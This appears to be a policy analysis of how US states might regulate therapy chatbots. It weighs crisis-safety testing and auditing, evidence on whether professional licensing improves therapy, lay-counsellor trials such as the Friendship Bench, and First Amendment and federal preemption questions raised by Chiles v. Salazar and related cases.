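The evidence on crises supports testing chatbots before release, because products differ widely, failures appear within a few messages, and developers can apparently fix many of them. VERA-MH shows what part of a licensing examination might look like. It uses 100 simulated users, 10 of whom are at no risk, and grades whether the chatbot detects risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, stays supportive and is honest about its limits. A language model does the grading, and its ratings match clinicians' ratings about as closely as clinicians' ratings match each other.

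Examiners would have to replace their questions regularly. When Stamatis and colleagues ran two older safety tests, nearly every model got close to full marks, so those tests no longer separate good products from mediocre ones. Examiners would also need to test the app people use, with its own instructions and filters, because many researchers test only the underlying model.

Delusions and dependence are harder to examine in advance. VERA-MH starts every conversation from scratch and has a recommended limit of 30 turns, so it cannot measure what happens over a month. The effect of longer conversations in DelusionEval is therefore a reason for continued monitoring, as are the swings between successive versions of GPT-5.

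Stamatis and colleagues' audit of 20,000 real Ash conversations shows how monitoring could work and how easily a company could oversell it. Software flagged conversations with possible signs of suicide or self-harm, and clinicians checked the ones that Ash's own safety filter had missed. They confirmed 80 cases, and in 77 of them Ash had still given crisis information. The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800, but at least 264 of those 800 conversations involved no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the rate was nearly 4%.

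Clinicians also read 600 random conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash gave crisis information in all six. That is encouraging, but with only six cases, the true failure rate among users at risk could be as high as 39%. An outside auditor would need to read many more conversations with people at risk and find out what happened to those people afterwards.

Some of the most quoted findings support neither an entry test nor monitoring. The stigma survey has no clear connection to how clients fare. OpenAI's estimates show that the stakes are high, but they don't show whether ChatGPT was helping most of those 1.2 million people or making them worse.

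## Whether licensing makes therapy better or safer

The evidence that licensing improves the average quality of therapy is weak. The case that it helps remove dangerous therapists is stronger, although boards seem to hear about only a small share of the harm. A state could regulate software for either purpose without the other.

### What economists have found

Supporters of human-only therapy argue that clients cannot judge the quality of therapy. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed how this can drive good providers out of a market. Clients who cannot tell therapists apart will pay only what an average one is worth. That is too little for some of the best-trained therapists, so they leave, the average drops, and clients will pay even less. A minimum standard can stop this decline by keeping out the worst providers.

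The same standard reduces the number of therapists and lets those who remain charge more. Licensing can cut the supply of workers by as much as 27%, according to the Knee Center's *Assessing scope of practice for marriage family therapists and clinical social workers* (2023). That figure is the top of the range for licensed occupations in general, not an estimate for therapists. In primary care, one of the closest comparisons for prices, the economist Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3–16%, with no change in infant mortality. Kleiner's review of the wider research, *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (2017), found little evidence that licensing had improved quality in many fields.

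*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others do not. It estimates that licensing reduces the total benefit to workers and consumers by an average of 12%. Workers bear most of the loss, because their higher pay covers only 60% of the cost of the required training. Consumers lose less, because they would value the improvement in service at about $8 for every $10 that licensing added to the price.

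This estimate may not apply to therapy, because every state licenses psychologists. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* notes that the analysis reveals little about occupations licensed in all states.

Licensing has helped in some fields. *Appendix C*, published by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists a study that linked early American midwife licensing laws to a 7–8% reduction in maternal deaths. It also lists a study of accountants that found no effect from requiring more university credits. One plausible reading is that licensing helps most when it excludes people with no training, and least when it requires another year of study from people who already have plenty.

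The studies closest to mental health examine looser rules rather than the absence of a licence. *Supply of mental health practices after prescriptive authority expansion for psychologists* (Shoulders and Plemmons, 2025) found that letting trained psychologists prescribe drugs increased the number of psychology and counselling practices. After Utah dropped its examinations for two grades of social worker, it issued substantially more licences, according to the state's licensing review office (Utah OPLR, 2024). Neither result shows whether clients got better or worse therapy.

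### Whether training and experience predict results

Licensing can raise quality only if its requirements are related to how clients fare. In 1979 the psychologist Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 studies that compared professionals with paraprofessionals, who lack full professional training. In most of the studies, the paraprofessionals' clients did at least as well. In 1985 Jeffrey Berman and Nicholas Norton excluded the weaker studies and found the two groups about equally effective. Many of these studies were small. The paraprofessionals also often had some training and professional supervision, so the results do not show that anyone can do therapy without either.

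A more recent comparison had school counsellors and psychologists deliver the same treatment to young people with social anxiety. The review *Quality improvement, implementation, and dissemination strategies to improve mental health care* reports that counsellors and psychologists followed the treatment equally well. Most results were similar too, but the young people treated by counsellors did worse on three measures straight after treatment, including the share who recovered. The reviewers considered the evidence insufficient either way.

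Studies that compare trainees with licensed therapists at one point in time have another weakness, according to the Society of Clinical Psychology, because the two groups may differ in many ways besides experience. It is better to follow the same therapists for years. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues did this with 170 therapists and 6,591 patients in *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* (2016). On average, the therapists' results got slightly worse with experience, according to a summary by the psychologist Daryl Chow. A German replication found largely no link between experience and results, according to FORRT's catalogue of replications.

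Therapists may lack the information they need to improve. A therapist whose client stops coming may never learn whether the client recovered or gave up, whereas a surgeon finds out quickly if a wound reopens. A second 2016 study followed therapists at an agency that regularly showed them how their clients were doing, and the therapists' results did improve a little each year.

The link between formal training and interpersonal skills is also uncertain. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, a 2026 study protocol, describes one study in which students further through a five-year psychology programme had better interpersonal skills, and another that followed students over time and found no such link. Courses that target these skills do seem to improve them.

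Individual therapists, however, do differ in their results. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* cites estimates that the therapist accounts for about 5% to 8.6% of the variation in clients' results, although some studies in which everyone followed the same protocol found no difference between therapists. At 5%, a therapist better than 84% of colleagues and one better than only 16% would get results about 0.45 standard deviations apart, roughly twice the pooled effect of generative chatbots on depression. But a licence does little to show which therapist is better. In the study behind the 5% figure, which covered 6,146 patients, therapists' age, experience and professional degree explained little of the difference between them.

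These findings weaken the argument that only people with a licensed therapist's training can help. They don't show that training is useless, because almost everyone who provided therapy in the experience studies had some, and researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal clients to untrained people.

### The Friendship Bench and its safeguards

Researchers in Harare tested whether lay health workers could treat depression and anxiety in Zimbabwe, which then had about ten psychiatrists for 13 million people. The workers were women with an average age of 53 and about ten years of schooling. They trained for nine days, whereas an Illinois counsellor trains for years.

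In *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention*, Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 24 clinics to offer either this "Friendship Bench" or improved usual care, which included an assessment by a nurse, brief counselling and medication if needed. All 573 patients scored at least 9 on a 14-point scale of symptoms. On the bench, a worker followed a script to help the patient choose one problem, such as unemployment, and plan a way to tackle it. Patients had up to six sessions and could then join a support group.

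The average score started at about 10.5 in both groups. After six months it was 3.81 with the Friendship Bench and 8.90 with usual care. About 14% of Friendship Bench patients still had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of those in usual care. Six Friendship Bench patients had suicidal thoughts, compared with 32 in usual care. However, interviewers could sometimes guess which clinics had the programme, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the sessions from that of the support group.

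With the lay workers, much of the safety that a licence is meant to provide came from screening, monitoring and psychiatric backup. Researchers excluded people who intended to kill themselves, were psychotic or were already in psychiatric care. They recorded every session and checked that the worker had covered the essential steps. After the third session the workers measured symptoms again, and a psychiatrist assessed anyone whose score had worsened by even one point or who had suicidal thoughts. If a patient missed a session, the worker telephoned and, if nobody answered, sometimes visited.

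Other trials of lay counsellors have mostly found benefits too. This selection comes from *A guide to selecting psychological interventions*.

| Trial | Who gave the therapy | Patients | Final check | Improved | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench, rural Zimbabwe, 2023 | Lay health workers | People with HIV | 12 months | Nothing | Depression, distress, HIV treatment |
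| Healthy Activity Program, India, 2016 | Community counsellors | Primary care patients with more severe depression | 12 months | Depression | Disability, suicidal behaviour, partner violence |
| Healthy Activity Program, Nepal, 2019 | Community counsellors | Primary care patients with depression | 12 months | Depression, daily functioning | None |
| Group interpersonal therapy, Uganda, 2003 | Community members | Rural people with depression | 6 months | Depression, daily functioning | None |

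The result of the later Friendship Bench trial is a reason not to rely on the first. Poor attendance does not explain that result, since about 88% of patients attended all six sessions. None of these trials compared lay workers with licensed therapists, which was not the practical question in places with hardly any therapists. The trials show that people with brief training can help when professionals select the patients and handle emergencies.

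### The United Kingdom

UK law protects some titles, such as "clinical psychologist", but not "counsellor" or "psychotherapist". The Professional Standards Authority, the public body that oversees health regulators, warns in *Look Before You Book* that anyone can offer counselling, even with no training.

The UK relies on voluntary registers instead. In a July 2026 submission to the government, the Professional Standards Authority counted 14 accredited registers for mental health, with more than 80,000 practitioners. Members must have appropriate training, and each register must handle complaints. The National Health Service in England requires registration for some psychological jobs, so employers do part of the work that a licensing board does in Illinois. People who pay privately have to check a practitioner's credentials themselves.

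The weakness of this arrangement is discipline. A dangerous therapist can keep practising after being expelled from a register or choosing to leave it. The UK Council for Psychotherapy, which runs one of the registers, warns in a briefing that unsafe practitioners can also move between professional bodies undetected.

In March 2026 the health minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to regulate counsellors by law or set minimum training standards (Smyth, 2026, *Mental Health Services*). In November an independent commission set up by professional bodies recommended statutory regulation after hearing from more than 4,000 people (UKCP, *Commission report sets out roadmap for the future of counselling and psychotherapy*). Those bodies would gain status from regulation, but they do not all agree on it. The NCPS, which represents over 16,000 therapists, worries that too much regulation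 would stifle the creativity that therapy depends on.

The UK is therefore a natural place to test whether licensing improves therapy, but nobody seems to have done so. The survey that asked clients about lasting bad effects covered only England and Wales, and there is no comparable American figure. The UK has had no obvious disaster, which is some evidence that entry standards matter less than their supporters think, but the evidence is weak because most harm in therapy happens in private.

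### What licensing boards catch

Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review counted about 370 complaints a year against the state's licensed behavioural health workers between 2018 and 2022. The complaints concerned about 295 people, or 2% of the workforce. The state substantiated about 120 of the complaints, meaning it took some action, even if it only sent a letter of concern.

That implies a workforce of nearly 15,000. If each of them saw only 20 clients a year, there was one complaint for every 800 clients. Many bad effects involve no misconduct, so boards should not expect a complaint about each one. But 1 client in 20 in the British survey reported lasting bad effects, so boards presumably never hear about most of the harm.

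The complaints are concentrated on relatively few people. In Utah, 37% were against someone who had faced a complaint before. The review office also found, in a national database of malpractice claims and licence actions, that 159 of the 360 Utah licensees with a report (44%) had at least two. This was the fourth-highest rate in the country, against a median of 25%. The office calls these people repeat offenders, which may be too harsh, because a single incident can lead to both a malpractice payment and a licence action. But if some therapists harm client after client, removing one of them protects many people, even if it barely changes the average result.

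The same figures suggest that Utah's system often fails to stop them. The office recommended continuous criminal record checks and letting licensing agencies search the national database. It also recommended more hours in which a supervisor directly observes trainees, in place of general experience hours that may not make therapy safer.

Boards are hard to compare because they count different things. Colorado's medical board received 1,721 complaints over five years and took 117 disciplinary actions, according to the state's review office, COPRRR. That is about 7%, compared with a third in Utah, but doctors attract different complaints and Utah counts milder measures. In 2018 the Texas Sunset Commission, which reviews state agencies, found that the state's behavioural health boards acted in good faith but had significant problems that their structure kept them from solving. No study appears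 to show how much harm any board prevents.

Colorado has tried regulating therapists through discipline without the usual entry standards. A seven-member board oversaw a register of psychotherapists who had no clinical licence. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Sunset Mental Health Professionals*, legislators closed the register to newcomers in 2020 but let those already on it continue as "unlicensed psychotherapists". They evidently decided that oversight alone was not enough for new therapists.

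### Which functions could carry over to software

Degrees and supervised hours are the hardest licensing requirements to justify applying to AI systems, because they seem to predict clients' results poorly and software makes it easier to measure those results directly.

Suppose the therapist accounts for 5% of the variation in clients' results. If a regulator ranks therapists by the average result of *n* clients each, chance accounts for (0.95/*n*) ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/*n*) of the differences between those averages. With 30 clients each, that is about 39%, so many good therapists would look mediocre. If chatbots differed by as much and each had results from 3,000 similar users, chance would account for less than 1%. A board that could not fairly rank psychologists by results might still be able to rank chatbots, if they served similar people and enough users reported how they were doing.

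A chatbot could also use the Friendship Bench's safeguards by excluding people whose problems are too severe, measuring symptoms after the third session and referring anyone who is getting worse to a clinician. Referrals require enough clinicians, which most consumer apps would struggle to provide.

Withdrawing a product is a fairly close equivalent to removing a dangerous practitioner. But a company could close an app after complaints and sell the same system under a new name, much as a therapist in Britain can move to another register. A useful register of therapy chatbots would have to record who owns each product, which model it uses and what happened to the owner's earlier products. It could record these details even if the state set no entry test.

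Licensing limits how many clients human therapists can see as a profession, because each new therapist needs years of training. A company would license a chatbot once and could then serve any number of people. If approval cost $5 million, that would be $5 per user for a company with a million users, but $500 per user for a start-up with 10,000. Licensing might therefore considerably reduce the number of companies that can afford to offer a chatbot, with little effect on how many people can use one.

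## Whether US states may require a licence for conversation

A counsellor's licence, unlike a surgeon's, mostly governs conversation, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. If therapy is speech, a law that reserves it for licence holders restricts speech, and the state has to justify that restriction.

Courts apply one of three tests. Under rational-basis review, the law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and most laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must advance an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts often used to treat professional advice as conduct that happened to involve words, so they applied rational-basis review to licensing laws. A 2026 Supreme Court decision made it much harder to treat talk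 therapy that way.

### Chiles v. Salazar

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. A 2019 state law forbids licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy, but lets them support a client who is exploring their identity or going through a gender transition. Counsellors who break the law risk a fine, probation or the loss of their licence.

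Two lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, rejected this because Chiles only speaks, and calling her speech a "treatment" does not turn it into conduct. The law also allowed counsellors to express one view but not the opposite one, the kind of restriction courts distrust most. The majority therefore required strict scrutiny and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply it.

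Gorsuch kept two exceptions for professionals. States may generally require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and they may regulate conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, can stop someone from burning a flag in protest.

Colorado compared its law to ordinary licensing and malpractice rules. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, and that a state's interest in qualifications does not automatically let it dictate a professional's opinions. This distinction helps states that want to license therapists, but the majority did not rule that such licensing is constitutional. The majority also noted that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, so a state might struggle to defend counsellor licensing as a long tradition.

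The majority was more comfortable with malpractice suits, because plaintiffs must prove an injury, which leaves professionals more room to speak freely. This supports the case for relying on liability instead of licences.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but thought a law restricting therapists' speech without favouring a viewpoint would be a harder case. Such a law might not need to pass strict scrutiny, because the state is less likely to be suppressing ideas it dislikes.

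Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, argued that Colorado was regulating a medical treatment and restricted speech only because the treatment consists of speech. She wrote that standards of care always favour some views over others and that states have enforced them for centuries. She feared that the decision might make speech-only therapies "effectively unregulatable". A state defending a neutral licensing rule could probably count on Jackson and perhaps on Kagan and Sotomayor, but it would need two more votes for a majority.

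### A licensing rule that failed

Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor licensed in Virginia, wanted to see clients in Washington, DC, by video. She needed a District licence to do so, and practising without one can be punished by up to a year in jail. Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* on 24 June 2026 that the District could not enforce this requirement against her.

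Kelly relied on *Chiles* to treat Brokamp's counselling as speech. He thought the rule failed even intermediate scrutiny, so he did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied. The District could not point to any harm by unlicensed counsellors there, and its officials had testified when the rule was adopted that they knew of no public need for it. The District could also have recognised Brokamp's Virginia licence, and would have done so if Virginia had recognised the licences of District counsellors, so a second licence can hardly have been essential to clients' safety.

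Someone with no training could not use the argument about recognising another state's licence. They could still argue that the District had no evidence of harm, so the ruling threatens licensing more than its narrow result suggests.

Brokamp had already lost a similar case against New York. A federal appeals court upheld that state's licensing law, citing legislative findings about the harm untrained practitioners can do. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in March 2024, according to the Institute for Justice's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Case Challenging New York's Restrictions on Teletherapy* (2024). The New York ruling came before *Chiles*, and Kelly was unimpressed by the parts of the state's record he saw, letters from a professional association and a lobbyist. Still, the two cases suggest that a licensing law is more likely to survive a challenge if the legislature collects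 evidence of harm before passing it.

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers also reads *Brokamp* as a narrow decision. Its *Federal Court Applies Chiles v. Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge* tells members to keep following each state's licensing rules. But the chapter worries that courts will undervalue the assessment, diagnosis and treatment planning that distinguish clinical work from ordinary talk. That describes the work fairly, but the District's legal definition of counselling also included assessment and diagnosis, and Kelly still concluded that Brokamp's practice consisted essentially of speaking.

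### Is a chatbot's output anyone's speech?

*Chiles* and *Brokamp* both involved human speakers. If a chatbot's replies are not protected speech, a state could probably ban AI therapy by showing only that the ban was reasonable.

Judge Anne Conway considered whether chatbot output is speech in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death. The company compared its personas to computer-controlled video game characters, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). On 21 May 2025, Conway refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reported. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but that right may not help it much if the output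 is found not to be speech.

The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the judge's reasoning. FIRE, a free speech organisation, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. No court appears to have resolved the question since.

The right could belong to the chatbot, the company or the users. The chatbot is the least plausible holder because it is not a person. The company has a better claim because its staff choose the training data and write the instructions, although none of them chose the particular sentence that a user reads. Users may have the most appealing claim. If a user wants to discuss her break-up with a chatbot, a ban interferes with her access to information and ideas, whoever or whatever produced them.

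A scripted app such as Woebot should have a stronger case against a licensing requirement than a generative chatbot, because people wrote its replies in advance, much as they would write a self-help book. A state might therefore have more freedom to restrict generative chatbots, whose replies nobody has checked.

### Applying this to bans on AI therapy

Even if courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, *Chiles* does not directly invalidate laws that reserve therapy for licensed people, because those laws limit who may provide therapy and don't favour one opinion over another. AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* suggested in 2025 that the decision could provide a "roadmap" for challenging the Illinois act, but the majority focused on viewpoint, so its opinion doesn't address much of what challengers would need to show.

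A company would still have good arguments. A chatbot cannot earn a licence, so the restriction on software is more severe than an ordinary entry requirement. The state could reply that the company may hire a licensed professional to conduct the therapy. It might also argue that the chatbot's words are part of an unlawful act, unlicensed practice. This second reply looks circular, because *Chiles* requires the conduct to be unlawful for some separate reason, and here the conversation itself is the offence.

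Under intermediate scrutiny, Illinois would have far more evidence of harm than the District did, including chatbots' unsafe replies to people in crisis. It would find it harder to show that its ban reduces the harm, since some users will switch to ChatGPT. The company could also point to less restrictive options, such as Utah's disclosure and privacy rules. The state's stated aim of protecting providers' jobs would not help it in court, because that aim has little to do with safety.

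Licensing the AI system avoids a total ban, but courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone may speak. They look for clear criteria and prompt decisions. Under ALEC's rule, a company gets a temporary licence if the official misses a deadline. This seems lax as safety policy, but it might make the scheme easier to defend in court.

The content of the examination could matter even more. Suppose a state fails a chatbot for agreeing with a user who believes he is a prophet. Most clinicians would approve of the decision, but the company could argue that the state is punishing one view and rewarding its opposite. A court might well accept such a rule when a user's life is at risk, but would probably be less sympathetic if examiners graded advice on divorce or religion. Standards based on measured results, such as how many users get worse, would be legally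 safer.

### Advertising rules

Speech that proposes a sale usually gets intermediate protection, but none if it is misleading or promotes something illegal. States can therefore ban chatbots from claiming licences they do not have. Brokamp did not challenge the District's separate restriction on professional titles.

Truthful advertising is harder to ban. Nevada prohibits claims that AI can provide mental health care, but a company with good trial evidence for its chatbot could argue that its claim is accurate. Illinois can more easily ban advertisements for AI therapy while its ban on the service stands, because a state may prohibit advertising for an illegal service. If a court struck down the ban on the service, the advertising ban would probably survive only for misleading claims.

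### Why nobody seems to have sued

No company or user appears to have challenged an AI therapy law in court, but companies are using *Chiles* against other laws. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes a suit by the software company RealPage against New York's limits on algorithms that recommend rents. Elon Musk's xAI made similar arguments against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed the provisions in May. Neither case had produced a ruling on these arguments by mid-July.

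NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sees the decision in *Chiles* as a broad victory. Its *SCOTUS to Colorado* argues that legislators can no longer avoid free speech review by describing limits on AI output as business regulation. This is plausible if AI output is speech. The paper also treats *Chiles* as a warning against compulsory disclosures, which goes too far because the majority expressly preserved more lenient review for factual disclosures in commercial speech.

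Companies that sell therapy apps may have a practical reason not to sue. To challenge a ban, a company normally has to show that it wants to do what the law forbids. Brokamp could easily show this because everyone agreed she was a counsellor. A company that sells its chatbot as a wellness product would have to tell a judge that the chatbot provides therapy, and the FDA could use that statement as evidence that the product is an unauthorised medical device. A user who wants access to the chatbot would not have this problem and might make a better plaintiff.

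### Which rules look safest

Courts have not decided how the First Amendment applies to most of these rules when the speaker is a therapy chatbot, so the ratings below are inferences from cases about human speakers and other products.

| Rule | Risk that a court strikes it down | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on false claims to hold a licence | Very low | The claims are deceptive |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | Low | The notice is factual and uncontroversial |
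| Lawsuits by injured users | Low to moderate | Users must prove injury, but companies may claim that the output is protected |
| FDA review of products sold to treat an illness | Low to moderate | The FDA has long regulated medical products, but few of them consist only of conversation |
| Licence for the AI system | Moderate to high | The company needs permission before its chatbot may speak |
| Ban on AI therapy without a licensed professional | High | The ban is broad, and states have less restrictive options |
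| Rule on which side a chatbot may take in a disputed matter | Very high | *Chiles* requires strict scrutiny |

If courts hold that chatbot output is not speech, most of these risks shrink sharply.

### Whether federal law could override the states

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Levy (2026) reported six months later in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge ahead* that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. Of the seven states on Ruder's list of AI therapy laws, all but Illinois and Nevada passed theirs after the order.

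Congress could override state laws but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Some members want to add federal rules instead. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by chatbots sue developers under product liability law, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

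The effect of any future federal override would depend heavily on its wording. A statute that blocked state laws "regulating AI" would probably override Illinois's 2025 act, but it might not affect the state's much older psychologist licensing act, which Illinois could then try to use against chatbot companies.

FDA authorisation might also displace some state rules. Federal law bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device if they differ from the FDA's. As with lawsuits over devices, this protection is strongest after premarket approval and less settled for the De Novo route. But FDA regulations generally leave states free to license the professions that administer or sell devices. Illinois could argue that it is regulating who may practise therapy, and the company could answer that the state is regulating the product if its rule keeps an authorised device off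 the market.

Courts have disagreed on whether states may restrict drugs that the FDA has approved. In 2014 a federal judge blocked Massachusetts from banning the opioid Zohydro. In 2025 a federal appeals court let West Virginia restrict the abortion drug mifepristone. A therapy chatbot would raise a new version of this question, but only once the FDA has authorised one. Wellness apps have no FDA authorisation, so they could not use it to challenge a state ban.
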